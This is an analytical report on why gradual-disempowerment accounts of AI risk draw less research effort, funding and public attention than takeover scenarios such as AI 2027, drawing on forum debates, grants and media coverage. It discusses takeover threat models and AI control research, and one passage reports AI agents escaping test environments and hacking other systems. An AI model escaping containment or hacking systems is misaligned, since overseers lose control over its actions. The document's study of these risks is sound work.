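Duvenaud thinks the most important question is whether problems that require cooperation get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might reach a deal, or they might race to make binding threats, and the weaker side might refuse any complicated agreement for fear of a trick. Researchers could run simulated negotiations like this with successive AI models to see whether more capable models settle more often. The test would cost little, but agreement in a simulation is only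 modest evidence about real governments.

### What each view implies for attention

The earlier benchmark converts Davidson's estimate into a target share, where the multiplier k is how much more good the same effort does on gradual failure. The table gives 10 percentage points to misaligned AI, 10 to power concentration and 1 to gradual disempowerment with alignment solved. The lower two rows assume that 2 of the 10 points for misaligned AI belong to gradual versions like the one in Davidson's first story. The 2 points and the values of k are invented.

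| View | Power concentration left out | Counted as takeover | Counted as gradual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's estimate, work can wait (k = 0.25) | 2% | 1% | 22% |
| Davidson's estimate, equal value (k = 1) | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| Partly misaligned versions added (k = 1) | 27% | 14% | 62% |
| Partly misaligned versions added, early work worth more (k = 3) | 53% | 33% | 83% |

The 22 per cent is too low for Davidson's view, because he thinks work on human coups is urgent. If power concentration counts as takeover, his estimate implies a target of 1 to 5 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round gave an estimated 2.5 to 9 per cent to gradual failure under the same classification, so a funder who agreed with Davidson would have no reason to think that too little. Someone who accepted the assumptions in the last row would want about four times the upper figure.

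Researchers' stated beliefs don't match Davidson's, at least in the 2020 survey, where their credences implied a target of 36 per cent. For 9 per cent to be right given those credences, k would have to be about 0.18, meaning that effort on gradual failure does less than a fifth as much good for its size as effort on takeover. Someone could defend that figure by arguing that work on gradual failure can wait or that nobody knows how to do it. Duvenaud has made a version of the second point himself, calling gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" than research on AI that suddenly turns against people, which he wrote is still underfunded in absolute terms. He also thought the choice between them might matter less than it seems, because the two kinds of work may need different skills.

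## Do the community's habits and incentives filter out gradual accounts?

After about a year and a half of conversations about the risk of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit argued in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that many AI safety researchers avoid the argument for it without quite disagreeing. If he is right, there is little work on gradual failure partly because habits and incentives steer researchers away from it, however good the argument is. His readers offered simpler explanations, most of which can be tested against votes, grants and staff numbers.

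### What Kulveit noticed

Kulveit described people who can discuss other arguments about AI catastrophe but turn away from gradual disempowerment. He borrowed the phrase "shell game" from another forum writer, who had used it for alignment plans in which the hard part always sits in some component nobody is examining. In conversations about gradual disempowerment, the hard part moves between the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit found this especially common among people who specialise in one of the three. They have good tools for thinking about their own subject, but those tools may rely on the assumption that the other institutions will go on needing people.

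Kulveit calls another reaction a flinch. A researcher nods along while he explains that AI could make human work less valuable, then skips the consequences for the state and wants to discuss the economic model, or whether machines will ever outcompete people at giving massages. Others treat the argument as a story they already know, such as Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems. Alignment researchers often tell him that aligned AI will solve the problem later, and that without aligned AI everyone is doomed anyway.

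Kulveit suspects that incentives are part of the reason. The leading AI laboratories began with worries about power and technical risk, and their plans for a good outcome rely on influence over the technology, which may give them little influence over the economy. His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is specific about curing diseases but offers little on what happens once the present economy no longer makes sense, beyond the need for a broad conversation. Careers, grants and professional networks outside the laboratories have grown up around particular ways of thinking about AI risk. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously.

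He calls all this a subjective account that his co-authors have not endorsed, though they sometimes found similar patterns when they compared notes. He ends by writing that he doesn't really know what is going on. His doubt is justified, because his evidence comes from conversations in which he was defending his own argument, and someone with good reasons to reject it can look to him much like someone who is avoiding it.

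A quick objection isn't always a reflexive dismissal. Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if AI reliably and cheaply did what its designers intended, though he admitted that he hadn't read the paper in detail. Duvenaud still thought the objection was an obvious one that the paper didn't directly address.

Leaving the problem to future AI isn't always avoidance. After Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, Douglas drew up a list of research projects that included a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members keep each other in line. He considered this project extremely hard and extremely important. His best guess was that people would have to wait for early aligned AI to solve it, but he saw no harm in trying sooner.

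### What his readers thought was happening

One reader told Kulveit to stop psychoanalysing people. The reader said most people had heard a short summary, thought it was wrong, and didn't trust the authors enough to study the details. The reader had stopped after the executive summary for the same reason. They expected faster progress, more concentrated power and greater difficulty in aligning AI with any goal at all, but called these reasons "weakly held and weakly considered". Kulveit replied that people ignore most arguments most of the time, and that he was describing how people behave once they do engage.

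Another reader blamed the effort it takes to judge such work, saying that people see so many big theories about AI and civilisation, most of them bad, that they dismiss new ones quickly. Kulveit replied that the introduction takes ten minutes to read and is easy to follow. The reader had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still found it easy to misunderstand, despite knowing its authors and much of the related work. They predicted that making the arguments 50% better would persuade few people, while a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would persuade many.

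Another reader thought researchers consciously chose other problems because this risk seemed vague and the others were easier to start work on. The paper's examples are small, and each illustrates a single abstract claim. This reader wanted a long, detailed and partly arbitrary story about what the state might look like in five years, or what cheap intellectual labour would do to a democracy. The leading critic under the original announcement had asked for much the same thing.

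Others pointed out that people have wrongly predicted for centuries that machines would leave workers with nothing to do, so a listener has to accept that this time is different before considering the rest of the argument. The word "gradual" also suggests many decades to people who expect advanced AI within a few years. One commenter wondered whether Americans find the argument harder to grasp than people from countries whose rulers have never needed to listen to them. The commenter gave the example of Belarus, where mass protests after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election did not sway the government.

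Several of these explanations could be true together, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Laboratory incentives | People outside the laboratories take more interest than people inside |
| Vagueness | Detailed gradual stories do about as well as detailed takeover stories, and work picks up once there are projects to start on |
| Cost of reading | Short texts do better than long ones |
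| Prestige | Interest grows after a respected person or venue endorses the argument |
| Quick disagreement | Interest matches what people believe about the risks |
| Lack of time | Many people approve of the argument and few work on it |

### Few people write detailed stories

A forum user asked a researcher who had written several concrete stories of AI catastrophe why there were so few such stories. The researcher guessed that writers are put off because any concrete story is almost certainly wrong and somebody with the right background will point out the mistake, which is demoralising. Such stories also take a long time to write and have no obvious use, and many of the people most interested in the future expected very fast progress, which leaves less to describe.

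These obstacles are probably worse for gradual accounts. The writer of a takeover story can stop explaining how elections or wages work once the AI has taken over. Someone who writes about gradual failure has to describe how the economy, the state and culture change over years, and an expert in any of them may find an error. In a comment on Kulveit's post, one reader linked to their own story, put the chance of anything even roughly like it at 0.1 per cent, and invited him to write a better one.

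This helps to explain why only two of the 48 titles on LessWrong's list of concrete stories are clearly about gradual failure. The shortage eased in early 2025, when three long texts appeared within about four months. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January, Rudolf Laine followed with a scenario, and in April Laine and Luke Drago published a series of essays.

### Readers want more than detail

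*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains how people could lose their economic value more concretely than Kulveit and colleagues do. In their scenario, companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay people off from the bottom of the organisation upwards. The essays also propose remedies, including technology that makes AI catastrophes less likely without centralising power, AI that extends what workers can do, and stronger democratic institutions. Thirty-two people reviewed early drafts, including Duvenaud and Tom Everitt, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

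Vagueness doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because *The Intelligence Curse* is less vague and still met resistance on LessWrong. One reader objected that it seemed to assume AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous. This reader had trouble worrying about employment when an economy run entirely by AI would include companies able to make chemical and biological weapons. Laine, who co-wrote the essays, replied that they describe "a class of concerns" and not a scenario, and that he and his co-author expect AI to keep improving. He said the other risks won't matter if misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2027, but he thought it would be a poor showing if nobody had worked on them in case it doesn't.

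A second critic, who had only skimmed the essays, thought that economic effects are weak and slow compared with coups, propaganda and lobbying. Laine answered that competition between states and companies works faster when technology changes faster, and that its effects often appear suddenly in a crisis, as they did in the world wars. Leaders who can see what is coming may also act before competition forces them to. The critic fairly replied that all of this applies at least as much to coups, and the added detail clarified the disagreement without reducing it.

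Laine also said that the essays were not written mainly for LessWrong. He complained that much basic discussion of alignment recognises only technical machine learning and one kind of moral philosophy, and dismisses economics, politics and history. Kulveit, who is in a similar position, made a complaint close to this one.

Laine's own scenario, *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, is a better test because, like *AI 2027*, it is a story with dates. Readers did take up its details. One suggested a constitutional amendment to guarantee support for citizens who are no longer productive, arguing it would be easier to win now than later. The reader thought aligned AI might then uphold such a law better than the average president would.

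The scores are less encouraging for gradual accounts. LessWrong's 50 highest-scoring posts from 2025, all with at least 304 points, include *AI 2027* (676) and joshc's takeover scenario (426), but not Laine's scenario, the essays or the announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Laine's scenario scored lower despite its detail. The comparison is imperfect because *AI 2027* had a team, its own website and Scott Alexander's rewriting, and it placed the crisis about two years away.

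Detailed gradual stories have done well before. Critch's production web outscored every other 2021 post on LessWrong's list of threat models, including two about takeover. One possible reason for the later low scores is that forum readers in 2025 expected faster progress. According to *L Rudolf L*, a page in an unofficial index of Alexander's blog, Alexander described Laine's scenario as an extremely slow takeoff that assumes researchers will solve alignment. Readers who reject both assumptions have little reason to admire the details. Quick disagreement would then explain the low scores better than vagueness does, though this doesn't show that the disagreement was careful.

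Reading time explains very little. LessWrong estimates that *AI 2027* takes 41 minutes to read and joshc's scenario 29. The executive summary that Kulveit and colleagues posted takes four minutes to listen to on the forum's podcast of curated and popular posts. The effort of judging the argument may still matter, because forum readers know more about machine learning than about states and cultures. But they aren't averse to economics, since a post on how studying economics misleads people about future AI has 359 points. They also don't punish attacks on the community's main agendas, as a post arguing against AI control research has 387 points.

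### What endorsements bought

The prediction about prestige is hard to test because the endorsements came so early. Mowshowitz praised the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* within weeks, so there is almost no earlier period to compare. His own experience is slight evidence against the idea, since he has a large readership but had made little progress with a version of the same argument. Alexander mentioned Laine's scenario as the 35th item in a list of links, which is much weaker than the strong recommendation Kulveit's reader had in mind.

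The International Conference on Machine Learning gave a more formal endorsement in July 2025, when it published the shorter version by Kulveit and colleagues. A jump in citations after July would support the prediction, but the Longterm Wiki lists only the total, which doesn't show whether the conference increased citations.

Christiano's 2019 post is probably the best evidence on the effect of an author's prestige. He was already one of the most respected researchers in alignment, and the post has one of the higher scores on the forum. Six years later, the *Shallow review* listed one agenda that is clearly about gradual failure, with an estimated five to ten people on it. His reputation seems to have drawn readers to the idea, but not many people to work on it.

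Beliefs don't explain that shortage either, at least for the researchers surveyed in 2020. Their credences implied that gradual failure should get about 36 per cent of the staff on takeover and multi-agent agendas, but in the *Shallow review* it had between 1 and 16 per cent. Either researchers have changed their minds since 2020, or they think work on gradual failure does much less good than work on takeover, or something other than their beliefs keeps them from doing it.

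### Laboratories and independent researchers

Some evidence suggests that laboratory staff think less about this problem than others do. Over two years, Duvenaud asked many people at the major laboratories, including founders, for details of a good future after AGI. He found that hardly anyone had thought much about it, and that nobody had a plan that went much beyond solving alignment while avoiding an arms race. The closest thing to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which Duvenaud thought barely covered power, the state and the role of people. He told a more optimistic forum commenter that almost nobody he had asked had thought nearly as much about it as the commenter had.

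Duvenaud didn't put the same questions to a matching group outside the laboratories, so the commenter may have been unusual. The Delphi study published in June 2026 offers a rough comparison. Its panel drew far more on universities than on leading AI companies, and it did not lean towards takeover. That is what Kulveit's explanation predicts, but university staff also differ from laboratory staff in their training and in what they expect from AI.

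There are exceptions inside the companies. Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic. Anthropic staff worked with him and Douglas on the study of disempowerment in chatbot conversations, and Been Kim of Google DeepMind led the proposal to use interpretability against gradual disempowerment. Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its safety plan, but it explained why and didn't deny that they exist. A fairly senior person at a large technology company, whose job now depended on AI, sent one of Kulveit's readers a link to the paper with a message that amounted to "we are totally screwed".

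Researchers outside the AI laboratories aren't reliably enthusiastic about gradual accounts either. MIRI's governance agenda has no main entry for a gradual loss of influence. Greenblatt, who works at the independent nonprofit Redwood Research, has written more about the problem than most critics. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, he doubted that the usual priorities and remedies were the best ones, and proposed narrower measures that he expected to achieve more for the same difficulty. He also doubted that people losing their economic value would lead to mass deaths, for instance from starvation.

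Forethought, another independent group, was more interested. It invited Douglas to give a seminar and interviewed him for the podcast episode *Is gradual disempowerment inevitable?*, and a staff member said that two colleagues were quite worried. One of them appears to be Davidson, but his *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the risk is mostly a form of misalignment or power concentration. A salary from an AI company can't explain the views of Greenblatt and Davidson, who both examined the argument closely and still gave it a lower priority.

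Kulveit's claim about incentives covers more than salaries, though. Redwood's main subject is AI control, and it has a grant of more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving, so its staff also have a stake in a particular way of thinking about AI risk. It is hard to find a group with relevant expertise and no such stake, and Kulveit and his co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* have their own. Comparing laboratories with independents can test only the narrow version of his claim, which concerns salaries, and the evidence for that version is weak.

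### From agreement to work

Grant decisions are a more direct test of whether institutions keep the subject out. Kulveit expected funders to be reluctant to support work that crosses several disciplines. But his own group received one of the ten largest totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. That fund is probably more open to such work than most. Rejected applications would show whether other funders are turning this work away, but funders rarely publish them. A Coefficient Giving staff member attributed most gaps in the field to a lack of promising applications, which would mean the problem lies with applicants rather than funders.

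The most revealing reply to Kulveit came from an alignment researcher who hadn't read the paper but had heard similar arguments a few months earlier. The researcher had found them important and didn't know how to refute the claim that people might lose control even after solving alignment. But they had many ideas for technical alignment and none for this problem, and noticed "an impulse to dismiss" it to justify continuing their technical work. They thought it made sense to continue because that work was going well, but suggested that others consider switching to this problem.

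This is one person's report, but it is more believable than an outsider's diagnosis because people seldom volunteer an unflattering motive. It also combines two explanations that Kulveit's critics tend to separate. The researcher had a good reason to prefer work they knew how to do, but that preference also made them want the other risk to be unimportant, which is the kind of distortion Kulveit suspected.

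Lack of time has a similar effect on people who already agree. One commenter had strongly supported many ideas but never returned to them. In this commenter's view, writers blame critics who haven't read their work, when the supporters who have read it won't act on it either. The commenter suggested that someone proposing a theory needs to explain why a particular reader should drop their current project for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that the danger is real.

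Douglas tried to provide that next step with his project list, so the list tests the prediction about ready projects. The copy on the EA Forum, from the group around Kulveit and colleagues, has 20 points. Seven people sent him plans, a noticeable number for an agenda with so few full-time staff. The project that GideonF summarised two months later had four of the paper's authors as mentors. Interest rose a little once there were projects to work on, but most of it stayed close to the original group.

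Another obstacle is the belief that somebody else will handle the problem. The sceptical member of staff at Forethought expected people to see the bad outcomes coming and act. A critic replied that this assumes others will address any real problem. If Kulveit's guess of fewer than ten economists was even roughly right, those others had barely started in 2025. One of his readers thought more economists would make no difference, since academics have almost no influence on governments' AI policies and the laboratories' own teams on social effects have little influence on their employers. On that view, people stay away because they expect the work to fail, so a longer list of projects would not attract them.

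## Does the same pattern appear in what the public reads?

Takeover accounts also get more attention than gradual-failure accounts outside the AI safety community. A video about *AI 2027* has more than 10 million views, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about human extinction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists. In October 2026, CBS News published a long article about gradual disempowerment on its website, with the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. But organisations in the AI safety community made or promoted much of the takeover material, so its popularity doesn't show what the public would choose for itself.

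### The audience for *AI 2027*

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks of its publication in April 2025, and 166,000 watched Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. By mid-May the *Times* had published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a later podcast with Kokotajlo, said that millions had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Forum users disagreed about whether Vance's interest had helped. One thought he still saw a pause in AI development mainly as a way to lose to China, while another was pleased that he hadn't dismissed the idea.

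The largest audience came through a video of the scenario that 80,000 Hours released in July 2025 on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reported that the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million by December, and Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, wrote that it had recently passed 10 million. The channel's second video was about "MechaHitler", the name that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, gave itself during a malfunction.

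| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Share of views arriving from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The channel's first two films had the same presenter and similar budgets, so the difference in views may be due partly to the subject. It may also be due to the novelty of the first film, which launched the channel, and to its extra three months online. The second film still did well, although it covered a real event and had no takeover plot. A film about gradual failure, made with the same care, could plausibly reach millions of people, but these two films don't provide a direct test.

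Views are also a weak measure of influence. The average view of the *AI 2027* film lasted about nine and a half minutes, so many viewers never saw the ending. Messinger said the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed what anyone did. He estimated that an hour of watching was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading the organisation's website.

The AI Futures Project didn't expect the scenario to make AI a leading political issue either. It predicted that in 2027 only 4 per cent of people would tell Gallup that AI was the country's most important problem. It noted that the poll's results are hard to shift, and that climate change had recently scored 1 per cent.

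Takeover has had some attention in Congress. At a June 2025 hearing on competition with China (transcript in House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a "rogue AI army", according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The image came from a 1999 film, so it is weak evidence that *AI 2027* had reached the committee.

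Other members worried about slower changes. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting where Min said that people in congressional districts would soon feel AI's effects and that Congress risked "a revolution on our hands" if it didn't prepare. Maxwell Frost worried that the technology would outpace lawmakers. These concerns are closer to gradual failure, because they are about whether institutions can still look after ordinary people. One important difference from gradual disempowerment is that a politician who fears a revolution assumes the public still has the power to start one.

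### A bestseller and the campaign behind it

Little, Brown published Yudkowsky and Soares's book on 16 September 2025. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, reported that it ranked seventh in print and electronic nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. These lists rank sales over a short period, so a high rank doesn't show total sales. One commenter noted the book's few Amazon reviews and asked what the ranking meant. Another replied that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock, so a good first week can lead to later sales.

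According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among the best books of 2025. The book's website lists 14 outlets that mentioned it, including the BBC, *The Atlantic*, the older Americans' organisation AARP and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. These outlets reach an unusually broad range of readers for a book about machine learning, although some of the mentions may be hostile.

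The LessWrong post celebrating the book's ranking said that "a large part of this community tried really hard" to achieve it. In August, Barnett (2025), who disclosed that he worked at MIRI, encouraged EA Forum readers to order early in *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* offered to support reading groups and possibly to give them copies. The following March, 80,000 Hours released a film about the book. Messinger and Floyd said their first two films had been "circling around the central message" they wanted to share.

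The best-known gradual-failure texts couldn't have benefited from a campaign like this because they couldn't appear on a bestseller list. *Gradual Disempowerment* is an academic paper and *The Intelligence Curse* is a series of online essays. Their form partly explains their smaller audience, and a trade book on the same subject might have done better.

### When gradual failure reached the news

In September 2026, several American outlets ran stories about AI killing everyone. Brown (2026) reported for Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that people in the industry thought it could happen within the decade. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explained a warning from a former Anthropic researcher. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* discussed whether such warnings were serious.

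Some of this coverage could apply to either kind of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some insiders who give a probability of doom mean literal extinction, while others include humanity's loss of control over society. Readers who see only the number can't tell which one an insider means.

CBS published its article on gradual disempowerment on 19 October, almost 21 months after Kulveit and colleagues released their paper. *AI 2027* got a long interview in the *New York Times* about six weeks after it came out. The CBS article began with the personal assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had been releasing. CBS interviewed Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, and he put gradual disempowerment "on the very top of my list".

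Even this article carried a video of a safety advocate calling for oversight if AI threatens humanity with extinction when CBS News published it on 19 October. By the following evening, the page had a new segment about an "often neglected" scenario. The first video may have been chosen automatically, but CBS already had extinction footage and had to make a new segment about gradual failure.

Two other sites covered the subject within a day. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, drew on the CBS interviews and added examples familiar to readers of the technology site Futurism, such as a hiker who got stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's plan. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) was more careful, noting that the paper described a possible future without giving a probability or timetable.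 It also cited an MIT report on more than 20 companies, in which workers spent more time supervising automated systems but showed no consistent change in skills. The EconoTimes article was more accurate but less alarming, which is a problem for anyone hoping that news coverage will spread the idea of gradual failure.

The public also comes across the gradual erosion of human judgement under other names. *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a developer's term for people who forward AI-written text or code without checking it. Sorted by stated purpose, this is a story about annoying colleagues, not catastrophe. Landymore linked it to a gradual-failure account only two months later. Counting all stories about work and dependence on chatbots as gradual failure might give such accounts a much larger share of public attention, but most of those stories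 don't claim that humanity could lose control of its future.

The idea had been available for years. *Scientific American* reprinted *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay written soon after the rise of ChatGPT, which describes the danger as "more philosophical than apocalyptic". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published Eisenpress (2024), *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, almost a year before the paper that Landymore credits with coining the term. Eisenpress introduced the subject by asking whether "an AI takeover" could happen gradually, and so presented gradual failure as a kind of takeover.

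### What the public's attention favours

Nobody appears to have measured how much news coverage goes to sudden versus slow AI catastrophes, or which kind the public finds more convincing. The available evidence is therefore about why particular stories did well.

Messinger's first explanation, apart from the film's professional look, is its subject. The BBC World Service's own video about *AI 2027* was unusually successful, and one by a smaller YouTuber, Mithuna, did eight times as well as that channel's average. Messinger also thought that a story keeps people watching. In the comments under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one viewer who had already read *AI 2027* said the film was more emotional.

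Takeover stories are also familiar. The Week's *AI*, an explainer on worst-case scenarios, traces the fear of machines overthrowing people through *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A reporter can refer to such a story in a few words, as Krishnamoorthi did with *The Matrix*.

*AI 2027* also had a prominent figure behind it, Kokotajlo. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo had turned out to be a "basically reasonable" history of the years that followed, and he described Kokotajlo's 2024 break with OpenAI, which the *New York Times* had covered. Journalists therefore knew Kokotajlo before the scenario came out, and some of its coverage is probably due more to him than to the idea of a takeover.

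Gradual failure is much harder to tell as a story. Rob Wiblin's interview with David Duvenaud for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in August 2025, is probably the fullest account for a general audience. Duvenaud draws a comparison with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and knew the right people but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also compares people who depend on a fixed state income to baby birds in a nest, where whatever one bird gets is taken from the others.

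Gradual failure is hard to turn into a film. Duvenaud expects life to look good for most people for a while, with the danger coming later, when a government decides that keeping a few people comfortable wastes resources that could support millions of digital minds. A film-maker would have to hold an audience through a long, pleasant middle act. The ending would also be hard to write, because Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth.

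In 2026 takeover stories could also refer to real events, since AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo in July, she asked why companies couldn't learn from each case, as she expected OpenAI to do after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kokotajlo answered that the most dangerous failures might stay hidden until it was too late to correct them. The incident gave them a concrete example that listeners had probably heard about. Gradual failure has no equivalent, because a state would stop needing its citizens over time, with no single event to report. CBS used product launches instead, which are frequent but don't look like steps towards catastrophe.

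### How the experts' filter differs

Experts have their own reasons to focus on takeover, mainly that it offers technical problems with methods already available. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a related criticism from outside the community in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that longtermists may give too little weight to risks with long chains of causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and societies then can't deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and think it gets far less attention because it is harder to model.

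Loi and colleagues acknowledge that this would need empirical testing. They also have a cause to promote, since AlgorithmWatch works on present harms. But their criticism is close to Kulveit's complaint about his own field, and they came to it from a very different position.

Their explanation can't account for the public's preferences, however, because few people choose a film about superintelligence for how easily its risks fit into an expected-value calculation. Researchers and the public judge accounts differently, but both happen to favour takeover, and gradual failure does badly with both. *AI 2027* easily meets the public's criteria because it has specific dates, an invented company and human deaths, although a scenario gives researchers no method to use.

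Loi and colleagues also suggested that extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. By that reasoning, companies should prefer to talk about takeover, since the remedies for gradual failure that Kulveit and colleagues discuss include taxing AI revenue and limiting AI's autonomy. Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller counts against this as an explanation of public attention, because their institute, MIRI, wants an international halt to the development of advanced AI, which would cost the companies far more than a tax.

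### Whether the two audiences are independent

The record is mixed on whether the public chose takeover accounts without any help. If it did, that would support the view that these accounts are more convincing, or at least better stories.

The AI safety community supplied most of the material. The AI Futures Project is part of that community and has grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Alexander presented the scenario to his blog's readers. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving, paid for the film and told its newsletter subscribers about it in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). The organisation wanted the wider public to "enter the conversation".

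Even Kulveit added a little to the publicity for *AI 2027*. He bet that it would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, and the AI Futures Project announced the bet in its round-up of reactions. Kulveit risked $800 to win $100, so he could expect to profit only if he was at least 89 per cent sure of winning.

Promotion doesn't explain most of the views, though. The newsletter went to about 500,000 people, so even if every subscriber had watched the film once, they would account for less than 6 per cent of its views by December. The newsletter may have given YouTube's software an early sign of interest, but the people YouTube then showed the video to were more likely to click on it than the early audience, many of whom came from the newsletter. The BBC's success with its own version is further evidence that the subject appealed to people beyond the community's reach.

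So the community strongly influenced which accounts were available, and the public strongly influenced which ones spread. 80,000 Hours covered both kinds of account, but it presented the takeover scenario in a cinematic film that took about 450 hours of staff time and Duvenaud's gradual-failure argument in a podcast interview. This comparison lacks audience figures for that interview and for the CBS article, but the difference in form alone would probably have given takeover a large lead.

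CBS's coverage of gradual disempowerment may also be less independent of the AI safety community than it looks. Its reporter, Shaun Raviv, is a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds his position. CBS discloses the fellowship beside his name but doesn't name the centre's donors. If they include AI safety funders, the community's money partly paid for the most prominent news article on gradual failure, and has helped to spread the gradual account as well as the takeover one. Otherwise, the article is better evidence of outside interest. Either way, CBS's editors chose to publish it and add a video segment of their own.

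Other signs suggest that the gradual account can spread without much help. The futurist and speaker Gerd Leonhard recommended it to his readers in *Must-Read* (Leonhard, 2026) after seeing a post about it on X. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently and thought this much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier and found that many people there talked this way. The essay is about people willingly handing over control, which is closer to gradual failure than to a seizure of power.

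The technology manager who sent one of Kulveit's readers a despairing message about the paper is a similar case. The paper has no characters or dates, so some people don't need a story to find the argument troubling. But the report is second-hand, and someone whose job depends on AI can see automation changing their own work, which may make the argument more persuasive to them than it is yet to a nurse or a farmer. A single message is evidence that the argument can reach people outside the field, but not of how often it does.

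Takeover accounts also reach people for whom gradual failure might seem more relevant. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, lists *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence, as a tool for strategic planning. People who manage hiring and redundancies have an obvious interest in an account that begins with the disappearance of wages.

The size of takeover's lead depends partly on how power-concentration accounts are classified. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". If power concentration counts as takeover, the whole scenario is a takeover account. If it counts as gradual failure, *AI 2027* covers both kinds, as Christiano's 2019 post does, and its millions of readers can't be counted toward takeover alone. The second classification is hard to justify, because power in the story changes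 hands within a few years through a deliberate race.

The sequel comes closer to covering both kinds of account. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project gives this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, invited Kokotajlo back on its podcast to discuss it, so the sequel could benefit from the first scenario's fame. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. Kokotajlo expects them to be very comfortable, and he relies on open research and competition among many AI providers to stop anyone from using AI to manipulate elections. Readers interested in the race to superintelligence will therefore also read about a country that no longer needs most of its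 people to work, the condition that Kulveit and colleagues think leads to trouble.
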